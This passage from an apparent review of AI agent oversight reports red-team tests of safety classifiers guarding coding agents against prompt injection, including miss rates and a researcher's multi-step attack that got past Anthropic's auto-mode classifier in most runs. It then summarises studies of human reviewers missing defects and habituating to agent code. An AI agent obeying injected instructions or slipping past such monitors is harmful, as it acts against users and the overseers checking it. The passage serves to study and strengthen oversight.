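Anthropic had two outside companies test auto mode. In Apollo Research's retest, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The retest included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

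Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode. The classifier therefore had very little left to stop.

The Auto-review checker reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% of attempts with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. The test used a browser connection made by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in either company's own browser tools.

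These tests used planted attacks. Ji and colleagues found a far higher miss rate in AmPermBench, where the danger came from vague requests. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got a multi-step attack past the classifier. Rehberger said the attack succeeded in about 80% of runs. Willison also reported that in a few of those runs, auto mode then blocked the agent's attempt to shut down the malicious program.

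### Fewer and larger reviews

An overseer could also ask people to make fewer decisions and spend more time on each. With half an hour a day, a developer can spend 18 seconds on each of 100 prompts or ten minutes on each of three larger reviews. The extreme case is a single review of the whole task at the end, but that may come too late to prevent wasted work.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared a single check at the end with occasional checks along the way. They placed the checks to minimise the expected total time, weighing the time each interruption takes against the time spent redoing work after an undetected error. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them. The study involved ordinary agent mistakes, so it doesn't show whether intermediate checks would help people catch harmful actions.

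More time doesn't guarantee a good review either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people finished code from an agent. Some of it contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal, and the participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

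Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that looking longer would have revealed the other defects. Participants' alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though 11 is a very small sample.

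Reviewers may also get used to larger units. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed to public projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

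The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They consider habituation more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it did not find the decline in the language of their comments that one might expect from habituation.
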